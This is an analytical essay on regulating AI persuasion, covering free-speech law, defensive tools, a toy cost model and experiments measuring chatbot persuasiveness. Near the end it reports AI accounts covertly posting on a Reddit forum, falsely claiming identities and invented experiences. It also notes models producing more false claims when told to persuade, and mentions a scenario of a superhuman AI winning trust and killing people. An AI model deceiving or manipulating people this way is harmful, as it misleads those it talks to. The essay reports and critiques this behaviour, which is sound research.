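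The listener's right can also support the case for restriction. People who have a right to receive information so that they can judge it have an interest in knowing who paid for it. The usual American remedy for bad speech is more speech, which works only if someone else can hear the original. The court in *Kohls* pointed to Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X, but nobody can attach one to a private conversation with a chatbot. This seems to me the best reason to doubt that courts should apply the *Kohls* reasoning unchanged to such conversations.

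Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but lets states restrict it by law where this is "necessary in a democratic society" for aims such as protecting the rights of others. Judges ask whether the restriction is proportionate. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights voted nine to eight to uphold a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. The majority accepted the aim of stopping wealthy groups from buying influence over public debate, and noted that campaigners could still use other media.

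The US Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion three years earlier in *Citizens United*, when it struck down limits on corporate spending on their own election messages. A cap on how many automated conversations one organisation may hold before a vote therefore has a fair chance of surviving a court challenge in Europe, but a poor one in the United States.

### Persuasion that helps people

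The second objection is that AI persuasion does some good. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory described it in their own words and gave their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, answered those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

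Researchers have since applied the approach to other beliefs. Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) cites 2026 work by Matthew Hornsey and colleagues on using AI conversation to reduce scepticism about science. AI might also encourage healthy behaviour. Burtell and Woodside describe an AI checking in on a patient about exercise, though as an illustration rather than a trial.

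How much of this a ban would stop depends on its wording:

- A total ban would stop all of it.
- Rosenberg's 2026 rule would stop the conversations about conspiracy theories, because the model adapted its case to each person and nobody had asked for help in giving up a belief. It could allow the exercise coach, if the patient asked for one and consented.
- A ban on political persuasion would spare a bot that defends the moon landings. It might catch one that corrects a false belief about a stolen election, or one that argues for vaccination where vaccines have become a party matter.
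- A ban on manipulative techniques would spare any bot that sticks to evidence. It would catch a coach that shames its client into exercising.
- Skladany's datarails would leave most of it alone.

Even a duty to warn users might weaken useful persuasion. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand found that a short notice saying that AI can be instructed to persuade, and may present information selectively, cut the shift in political attitudes by about 48%. They did not test whether the notice also weakens useful persuasion, but earlier studies found that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it.

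Supporters of restriction can reply that the best-documented benefit came from evidence, so a law against manipulation would not affect it. They can add that a good cause doesn't guarantee good methods. McKenna describes a long-standing worry that science communicators who want the public to be "pro-science" become less open about complications and uncertainty. An AI system instructed to raise vaccination rates could have the same fault, and its operator might not notice. These replies work well against a defense of all useful persuasion, but they don't support the total ban or Rosenberg's wide rule, since both would also forbid honest argument.

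### Almost anything can persuade

The third objection rests on the fact that persuasion need not involve words, as the Thai restaurants in Burtell and Woodside's example show. It would hold even if no constitution protected speech and AI persuasion had no benefits. Burtell and Woodside wrote in 2023 that AI models could not open restaurants, but that more general systems might gain other ways to persuade without words. Recommendation systems already do this by choosing what people see next.

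A complete ban on AI persuasion would cover most useful AI. If the ban instead listed particular forms of persuasion, such as conversation, persuaders could switch to a form it left out. For example, a travel assistant that never praises a hotel can still put the sponsor's hotel at the top of every list.

Legislators often narrow broad ideas. Almost anything can injure a person, so the law forbids specific conduct, such as assault and careless driving, rather than injury in general. Loopholes also matter less when they are expensive to use. A government that has to open restaurants to improve its reputation will win people over slowly, and supporters of restriction mainly worried about cheap, fast persuasion. But the sponsored hotel list is also cheap, so a law that covered only conversation would leave a significant gap.

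Narrowing a law can also make it vague. AB 2839 covered only content that was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects, and the Eastern District of California held that this standard was too vague to obey. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders, for example, might please the candidate's supporters and repel everyone else, so whether it does harm depends on who sees it. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris parody that had started the case.

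### Who decides who may persuade

Lawmakers could avoid defining persuasion by deciding who may use powerful persuasive systems, as in the licensing scheme that Burtell and Woodside considered. But the people granting the licences would be in politics themselves, and could favour their allies without banning any opinion.

*Kohls* is a mild example. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the parody of Harris, a fellow Democrat, and then signed laws that he believed would make it illegal, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. The institute has an interest in telling the story that way, but the text of AB 2839 supports part of the complaint. Candidates could post deceptive content about themselves, and broadcasters could air it, if they added a disclaimer. Ordinary critics could not post such content unless they labelled it as satire.

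People who favour regulation share the concern. Megan Iorio is a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which filed a brief in support of AB 2839. On the September panel, Iorio said that officials' wish to control which viewpoints people encounter is probably the largest First Amendment danger in this field. Barthold (2026) goes further in *AI and the First Amendment*, concluding that protecting AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what AI may say.

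The best reply is that a handful of companies already decide what their chatbots will argue for, and no voter chose them. This is close to McKenna's worry about a few powerful actors dominating the stock of arguments, and keeping the state out does nothing to address it. States also license doctors and financial advisers without gaining much influence over public opinion, because the licensing exams have little to do with politics.

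That supports licensing chatbots that sell investments much more than licensing chatbots that discuss elections. The closest American precedent for licensing the latter is broadcasting. In 1969 the Supreme Court let the government require broadcasters to cover public issues fairly, reasoning that frequencies were scarce. It later refused to extend that reasoning to newspapers or the internet, and chatbots aren't scarce in that way either. A user who dislikes one company's chatbot can also switch to another, whereas a government's restrictions are harder to escape.

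### Rules that survive the objections

A few narrower rules get past all three objections.

The safest restriction is a rule against false or misleading sales talk, including a hidden sales target. Such a rule concerns commercial speech and leaves honest argument alone, and courts have long experience of deciding what misleads a customer. Some of it needs no new statute. Texas sued OpenAI in October 2026 under the state's existing consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

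A duty to name the sponsor of a commercial chatbot should also survive a free speech challenge if the notice is short. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to block California's requirement that developers disclose what is in their training data, and that xAI has appealed. A duty to name the sponsor is less secure for political chatbots, because the *Kohls* court applied strict scrutiny even to plain transparency rules outside commercial speech.

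The Eastern District of California itself suggested an election rule limited to demonstrably false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. A chatbot that told people the wrong voting day would break it. Officials would not have to judge opinions, and the rule would not block any useful speech.

Rosenberg's narrow proposal, a ban on covertly reading people's faces and voices to persuade them, probably belongs here too. It would apply whatever the chatbot was arguing for, and it would still allow the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which needed only text. No court has yet ruled on such a ban.

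All four rules would still allow the housing chatbot to frighten tenants with talk of eviction, as long as it didn't lie about voting or read anyone's facial expressions. To stop this, an American legislature would have to regulate political argument for being unfair, and under current rulings it would almost certainly lose in court. A European legislature could try, if it could show harm serious enough to justify the restriction.

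## The case for spreading defensive tools instead of a ban

Even a rule that survives every free speech challenge binds only the people who obey it. Some opponents of a ban rest their case on this fact and would rather put the effort into defensive tools. Their argument has five steps:

1. A ban on persuasive AI stops the firms, charities and campaigns that obey it.
2. Criminals and hostile states don't obey it, and they keep the technology, since nobody can recall an open-weight model.
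3. Persuasive power therefore moves towards criminals and states.
4. The public has lost access to comparable tools, so it is less able to resist.
5. Society should therefore spread defence as widely as attack.

Burtell and Woodside supply the third step for bans on commercial use. Where anyone can rent a persuasive system, a campaign may need only money. If regulation takes those services off the market, a campaign will also need AI experts, who are scarce. That gives a foreign intelligence service, which can employ its own experts, an advantage over a tenants' association, which can't.

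The other steps draw on writers who were mostly thinking about hacking and bioweapons, and who are friendlier to law than the argument suggests.

### Why limits on access wear out

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why the technology spreads. Building the best model costs more every year, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way, Toner writes, inspectors would start with a few enrichment plants and end up checking anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

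Toner concludes that governments should stop trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation indefinitely and instead treat the gap between the newest models and the freely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". During this period, society knows what is coming and can prepare. Toner favours lengthening it modestly, for example by delaying open equivalents by months or years.

The essay deals with hacking and biological weapons, not persuasion, but its reasoning carries over fairly well. Talking a pensioner out of their savings also takes a fixed level of skill, because pensioners don't get harder to fool as models improve.

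The buffer may be short. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are a few months behind the leading ones at most (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They accept that restricting access might help in the short run. But to keep the gap open, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and then license new releases, tightening the controls each time the technology improved.

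### Defence at the receiving end

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued a year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that the defences should sit mainly outside the model. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password. The criminal collects personal details from social media, picks targets, writes the messages and then uses the stolen passwords. The model may receive only a request for a persuasive email, which doesn't reveal whether the email is for marketing or phishing. They would therefore rely mainly on mail filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training, which developed over decades in response to human attackers.

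The best argument for defensive tools is that a filter can work whether a message came from a company, a gang or a foreign intelligence service, but enforcing a ban in court requires identifying a defendant.

Manipulative conversation is harder to defend against than phishing, however. A phishing email usually leads to a fake page or bad link that software can recognise, but a manipulative conversation may lead only to a changed vote or a deeper attachment to a chatbot. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years without disaster, because defenders had them too. But a software company can find a flaw once and send the repair to all its customers, and there is no equivalent way to protect a million voters from manipulation.

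In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They thought earlier tests had asked too little of participants, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

Newer experiments weaken the case for this forecast but don't refute it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, tested AI against skilled people with strong incentives to win. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, reports that the four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, about policy issues and charitable donations. AI won reliably, and the humans matched it only when the researchers artificially constrained it. A donation is the kind of small sacrifice that Narayanan and Kapoor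 had already discounted. But they based their forecast on the belief that humans are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, which now looks doubtful.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has written more directly about defending people against persuasion. *d/acc* (2025), short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", sets out the general programme. It argues that people should speed up the technologies that protect them, but only in ways that don't give more power to a central authority. Buterin wants safety that does not depend on the "good guys" being in charge. The essay warns that when everyone agrees to hold a technology back, whoever cheats most gets ahead. Buterin grants that restraint can work for a time, as it has with nuclear weapons.

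*My response to AI 2027* (2025) applies this to persuasion. It answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI wins people's trust and later kills them. Buterin would give each person an AI that runs on their own device and is explicitly loyal to them. A super-persuader would then have to convince someone helped by an AI almost as capable as itself. An early example of such a defensive tool is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans for suspicious content on the user's phone. Buterin would also like a more fragmented internet, so that no single source dominates what everybody hears.

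Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such tools would be very difficult, and suggests that it may be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and the programmers who make the key decisions. That may work if a few decisions settle everything, but it would not help the fund seller's customers.

### The laws these writers accept

Buterin describes the programme as "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less, but also supports several kinds of law. *My response to AI 2027* backs transparency rules for AI companies and a slower approach to superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on advanced hardware. *d/acc* favours legal liability for harm. Buterin would place liability first on users, because they decide what the AI is for, and then also on the companies that deploy and develop it, because they can afford to pay. A customer could then sue an investment firm that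 told its chatbot to push a bad fund.

Kapoor and Narayanan object most to "extraordinary" interventions, meaning measures that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restrict people who are not directly responsible, or bypass normal lawmaking. A licence for every capable model would probably meet the first two descriptions, since it burdens toolmakers for what a few of their customers might do. The objection has little force against a statute banning secret sales targets, because the statute falls on the firm that set the target. *AI as Normal Technology* describes social media as a case in which market forces failed to align revenue with public benefit and regulators were slow to act. Chatbots that sell things through private conversation look like quite a similar case.

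In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also worry that limits on AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they hinder good uses along with bad ones. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability at a given level of spread. But they recommend adaptation alongside limits on development and spread.

So these writers offer little support for treating defensive tools as a substitute for a ban. Their strongest objections are to lasting limits on who may have capable models, and those objections apply only weakly to laws about what people do with the models.

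### Does a ban leave anyone worse off?

Every criminal law has criminals who ignore it, as Kokotajlo (2025) argued against Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Society deals with murder by hunting down murderers, because equipping everyone with body armour isn't feasible. Kokotajlo agreed that armour is preferable where it works and thought people should decide case by case.

A ban that leaves criminals with a larger share of persuasive power also hasn't necessarily "moved" power towards them, because their share can rise while the amount they have stays the same. Suppose nine firms and one gang each manipulate 100 people a year, and a ban stops the nine firms. The gang's share of all manipulation rises from 10% to 100%, but it still manipulates only 100 people, and 900 fewer people are manipulated overall.

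The ban would do harm only if it had some further effect. It might remove lawful persuaders that had been limiting the influence of unlawful ones, such as a political party's chatbot that answers rumours spread by a foreign state. The firms' customers might go to the gang instead. Or the ban might take away people's defences, as the fourth step of the argument assumes.

Whether a ban would also block defensive tools depends on its wording. A total ban would forbid an AI system from talking a widower out of wiring money to a fake fiancée, because that changes what he does. Rosenberg's 2026 rule would forbid it too, even if the widower had asked for advice, because money is not among the subjects it exempts. Skladany's datarails might leave a protective tool unable to recognise some of the tricks it should warn about. *AI as Normal Technology* makes the same point about hacking, arguing that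 if developers make their models useless for finding software flaws, defenders lose a tool while determined attackers train their own.

This fear has some historical support. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software, partly because criminals might use it, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking.

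A ban limited to manipulation would still allow the widower's adviser, as long as it gave him honest reasons. So the fourth step is a good objection only to broad bans.

### Who would build the tools?

Spreading defensive tools also requires someone to supply them. Firms that persuade people earn money from each sale, but firms that sell protection have to find customers who believe they are in danger. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observed that Buterin had left open what market changes would get defensive technology supplied. Buterin has since pointed to protection from scams as a natural market, which seems right because people know they don't want to be scammed.

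In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one beforehand. The experiment with GPT-4 Turbo and conspiracy theories is a partial answer, but its participants had signed up for a study. A person with a delusion would have to choose to open the tool, or a relative would have to persuade them to.

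Governments could pay for the tools, but Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their approach has struggled here. It requires legislation, funding, cooperation between agencies and early warning systems, and they describe the American record so far as underwhelming. They think restrictions tempt politicians partly because one branch of government can impose them alone. Their preferred policy therefore requires more work from government than a prohibition does, at least at the start.

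A protective assistant could also become a persuader. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes an assistant so reliable about everyday matters that its user lets it summarise the news and comes to trust it more than human friends. Buterin's loyal analyser would be in much the same position. Running it on the user's own device makes it harder for a company to change it later, but some company or volunteer still trained it. Kokotajlo objects that in the AI 2027 scenario nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. *Risks from AI persuasion* also predicts that people who fear manipulation will shut out whatever contradicts their ideology, and a filter would make that easier.

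### A comparison with invented numbers

A small model helps to show what the disagreement depends on. Every number in it is invented.

Let the total harm from AI persuasion be 1. Let *L* be the share caused by actors who would obey a ban, and *c* the fraction of their harm that the ban removes. The ban then removes *cL*. Let *a* be the share of people who use a defensive tool, and *d* the fraction of harm it prevents for each user. If harm falls equally on users and non-users, the tools remove *ad*.

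Suppose that *c* is 0.9 and that *a* and *d* are both 0.5. The tools remove 0.25 of all harm. The ban removes 0.9*L*, which is more than 0.25 when *L* is above about 0.28. So a ban can do better than tools here even if criminals and foreign states cause 70% of the harm and ignore the ban completely. Anyone who says that a ban is pointless because criminals ignore it must believe that *L* is small, or that tools work better than assumed here.

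Assuming that harm is spread equally probably overstates the benefit of the tools. If the people who install them are already the most careful, they faced less harm to begin with, so the tools remove less than *ad*.

The ban looks worse if customers move to illegal suppliers. Let *s* be the share of the removed harm whose victims do so, and *m* the factor by which those suppliers multiply that harm. The ban then removes *cL*(1 − *sm*). If a fifth of the victims move and the illegal suppliers are twice as harmful, the threshold for *L* rises from 0.28 to about 0.46. If half move and the illegal suppliers are more than twice as harmful, the ban does more harm than good.

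How many users would move depends on whether they wanted the product. The fund seller's customers thought they were getting neutral advice, and few will seek out another deceptive firm. People who have lost a companion bot they loved may well look for an illegal copy.

In the model, a ban and defensive tools can be used together. If the ban acts first and the tools then prevent the same fraction of the remaining harm as they would alone, the total harm left is (1 − *cL*)(1 − *ad*). The table shows the harm removed, assuming no movement to outlaws. The last column also assumes a ban broad enough to make the tools half as effective.

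| *L* | Ban alone | Tools alone | Both | Both, if the ban halves *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

In the model, using both measures always beats using either one alone, unless the ban damages the tools or drives people to worse suppliers. When law-abiding actors cause only a tenth of the harm and the ban halves the tools' effect, the combination scores 0.20, which is worse than the 0.25 for tools alone. The argument that a ban would disarm the public depends on this situation. The model leaves out the cost of the tools and the value of any useful persuasion that a ban stops, and that lost value counts heavily against a broad ban.

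Nobody can estimate *L* with confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how wrongdoers use AI. But *L* must vary widely by type of harm. For romance scams and password theft, it is close to zero, because the perpetrators are already breaking the law. For companion bots that guilt-trip their users and advertising inside chatbots, it is probably close to 1, because registered companies run most of the services. For elections, it falls somewhere in between.

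The usefulness of defensive tools probably varies in the opposite direction. People who fear scams will gladly install a program that warns about them, but people attached to a companion bot have little reason to use one that advises them to leave it.

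## How strongly AI persuades people

The case for a ban or a filter depends on how strongly AI persuades people. In experiments with more than 100,000 participants, the effects were large by the standards of political persuasion. But they fade within months, and they depend on people giving a chatbot several minutes of attention, which voters rarely give a political campaign.

### How to measure persuasion

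Suppose a researcher wants to know how persuasive the housing chatbot is. The researcher recruits people online and asks each of them how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that the city should allow taller buildings near stations. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk to the housing chatbot, and the other half talk to a chatbot about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards everyone answers the question again. If average agreement is 62 among those who talked to the housing chatbot and 52 among the rest, the chatbot has an effect of 10 percentage points (pp).

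The control group has a neutral chat because people's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice, and some may change after ten minutes of typing to any machine. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation.

An effect of 10 percentage points is an average, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them may have moved by 50 while the others didn't move.

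### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. In them, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average persuasive effect was 9.4 percentage points. The table shows how much each change to the system added to the effect.

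| Change | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 pp | 8.3 pp |
| Post-training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 pp | 7.3 pp |
| Post-training for persuasion, leading commercial models | 0.6 pp | 9.8 pp |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 1.6 pp | 10.6 pp |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 pp | 8.5 pp |

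In the post-training method that worked, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that the second model scored highest, much like the team of speechwriters that Burtell and Woodside had imagined. This made a small open model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one. Training a model only to imitate successful conversations did not measurably increase its persuasiveness.

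Ordinary updates can also make a chatbot more persuasive, whether or not the company intends it. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. That is more than the predicted gain from using a hundred times as much computing power.

Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, much less than many people had feared. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the user's opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than 1 pp. Even without a profile, a chatbot can respond to what the user types. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved participants by 6.1 pp, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 pp more than the message did.

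Researchers disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which neither tailored messages nor conversations with AI persuaded people more than a single basic argument. This suggests that tailoring adds little.

### More claims, and more false ones

The prompt that asked for facts did best, apparently because it made the models produce more of them. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Across the experiments in *Science*, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3 percentage point increase in persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among the commercial models.

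The pattern has exceptions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that the same prompt cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, but slightly increased the effect of models from three other companies.

As the models made more claims, they also got more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings mostly matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinion by 15.9 percentage points, or by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the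 start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

Lying does not seem to make AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The imitation training made the models more accurate without making them more or less persuasive. The false claims probably appear because a model told to supply 25 facts runs out of accurate ones.

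Listeners are not good at detecting false claims. In later experiments by the same group, participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. False claims also left people feeling they had learned something, just as true ones did. So a persuader isn't penalized for being careless with facts, although lying doesn't help either.

### AI against skilled people

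Those later experiments, which Clark described, tested AI against expert humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

The human competitors were strong. The researchers held a four-round tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Nineteen professional canvassers also took part, and the median canvasser had already held about 10,000 conversations.

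| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated persuasive effect above the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

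Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers then limited the AI to roughly a debater's reply length and writing speed. A debater needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had been writing 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

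This suggests that AI beats skilled people by supplying more information in the time available, without needing special insight into human weakness. Participants' ratings support this. The slower AI's ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much people felt they had learned, and about half as much for how well it seemed to understand them. Some uncertainty remains because the researchers restricted speed and length together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The humans also could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as they could in ordinary life.

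Even the restricted AI matched some of the best debaters in the world, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once.

The mechanism also complicates the definition of rational persuasion, which requires evidence that a person can weigh. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so 37 claims is about one every 23 seconds. The housing chatbot could argue honestly at that pace and still give a tenant no real chance to check its claims.

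### Votes, signatures and money

A person may move a few points on a scale without acting differently, so Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked about real candidates. Before the 2024 election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports larger effects elsewhere, with opposition voters shifting by 10 percentage points or more in many cases.

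The Spokesman-Review reported that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them. In the United States, one in 25 did, perhaps because most Americans had already made up their minds about Donald Trump. These figures measure the preferences participants stated, not how they voted.

The chatbots mostly relied on facts here too. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) points out that the models were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. This was true even when they had explicit instructions to be truthful (Nature Asia, 2025).

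Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 participants. A conversation raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, and a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. A conversation takes longer than a video, so the advertisement may be as persuasive per minute. These figures count people who came to support the policy, so they aren't comparable with shifts on the 0 to 100 scale. Anthropic's Claude models persuaded most and xAI's Grok least. In the first experiment, no model refused to persuade participants.

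AI persuasion affects people's actions differently from their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another.

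But the approaches that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds and the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Mixing all the methods raised it by 23.7 points. The other methods included getting people to plan when and how they would act, moving them from small commitments to larger ones, and having them imagine their regret if they did nothing. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but it got signatures mainly from people who did.

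AI has also beaten professionals at raising money. The contest with expert humans included 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus, or about 7p per person, and the AI by 21.3 points, or about 21p. The canvassers had to work by text, so they could not use their voices or faces.

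### Why one review found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons of AI with people and found practically no difference in persuasiveness. The standardised effect was 0.02, where 0 means no difference and 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

The review came out in December 2025, but its search for studies ended in May. The search found only seven studies with 12 comparisons, and five of those tested models from the GPT-3 family, which were years old by then. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message and could not reply.

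That format removes the advantage AI has in conversation. A person with an afternoon to write 200 words can include as many facts as an AI can, so based on the experiment with the restricted AI, we would expect the two to be about equally persuasive. The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain, so their average is a poor guide to any particular case. The review fairly describes what older models could do with short texts, and it does not contradict the newer results on conversation.

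### From paid participants to ordinary voters

Almost everyone in these experiments was paid to take part, whereas campaigns have to attract people's attention. The 2026 midterm elections in the United States give some idea of how often they succeed.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, used them in his campaign even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". Republicans had generally adopted AI faster. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) quotes an operative who expected AI agents to start persuading voters by phone.

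In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Marty Santalucia of the texting firm Vector Political says that 5% to 10% of recipients reply, and that 10% to 20% of those who reply go on to exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, 0.5% to 2% of recipients have a conversation about as long as those researchers tested. If each of those conversations shifted a voter by 10 percentage points, the average shift across all recipients would be 0.05 to 0.2 percentage points.

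That could still matter in a close race. The firm reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts. If one person in 25 changed sides, as in the American experiment, 800 to 1,200 people would have switched across all its clients. The true number is probably lower, because many of the conversations were short and people who answer a campaign's texts may already support it. For comparison, Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes the modest effect of campaign texts in general.

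The effect also fades with time. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after slightly over a month. In September 2026, participants in the contest with expert humans answered questions again, five to ten months after most of the conversations. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to almost nothing. Neither had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

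During those months, participants also followed the news, talked with friends and heard other people's arguments, so 1.9 percentage points is roughly the effect that lasts in ordinary life. But during the experiments, they heard only one side. In an election, both parties can use chatbots, and their effects may largely cancel out unless one party reaches many more people.

The fading of persuasion matters less when the effect only has to last a short time. A campaign can start its conversations in the final week before a vote, and a fund seller needs a customer to stay convinced only until the money has moved. Companion apps and assistants can also repeat a message every day, though nobody has yet tested whether repetition sustains or strengthens the effect.

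### Persuasion that people did not sign up for

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested persuasive AI outside a survey. They ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, without telling the forum's users. They used AI to infer users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment, Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the researchers withdrew their paper.

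In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators released. They used a language model to classify the comments and checked samples by hand. In 43% of the comments the AI falsely claimed an identity, such as a trauma counsellor or a member of a religious or racial group, and 65% appealed to personal experience that the AI did not have.

Each account reportedly won between 6 and 12 "deltas", which users award to commenters who persuade them to change their view. But the released comments include no comparison group, so they can't show how persuasive the accounts were. They do show that an operator who ignores the rules can invent a person whom the target will trust, a tactic largely missing from the laboratory studies.

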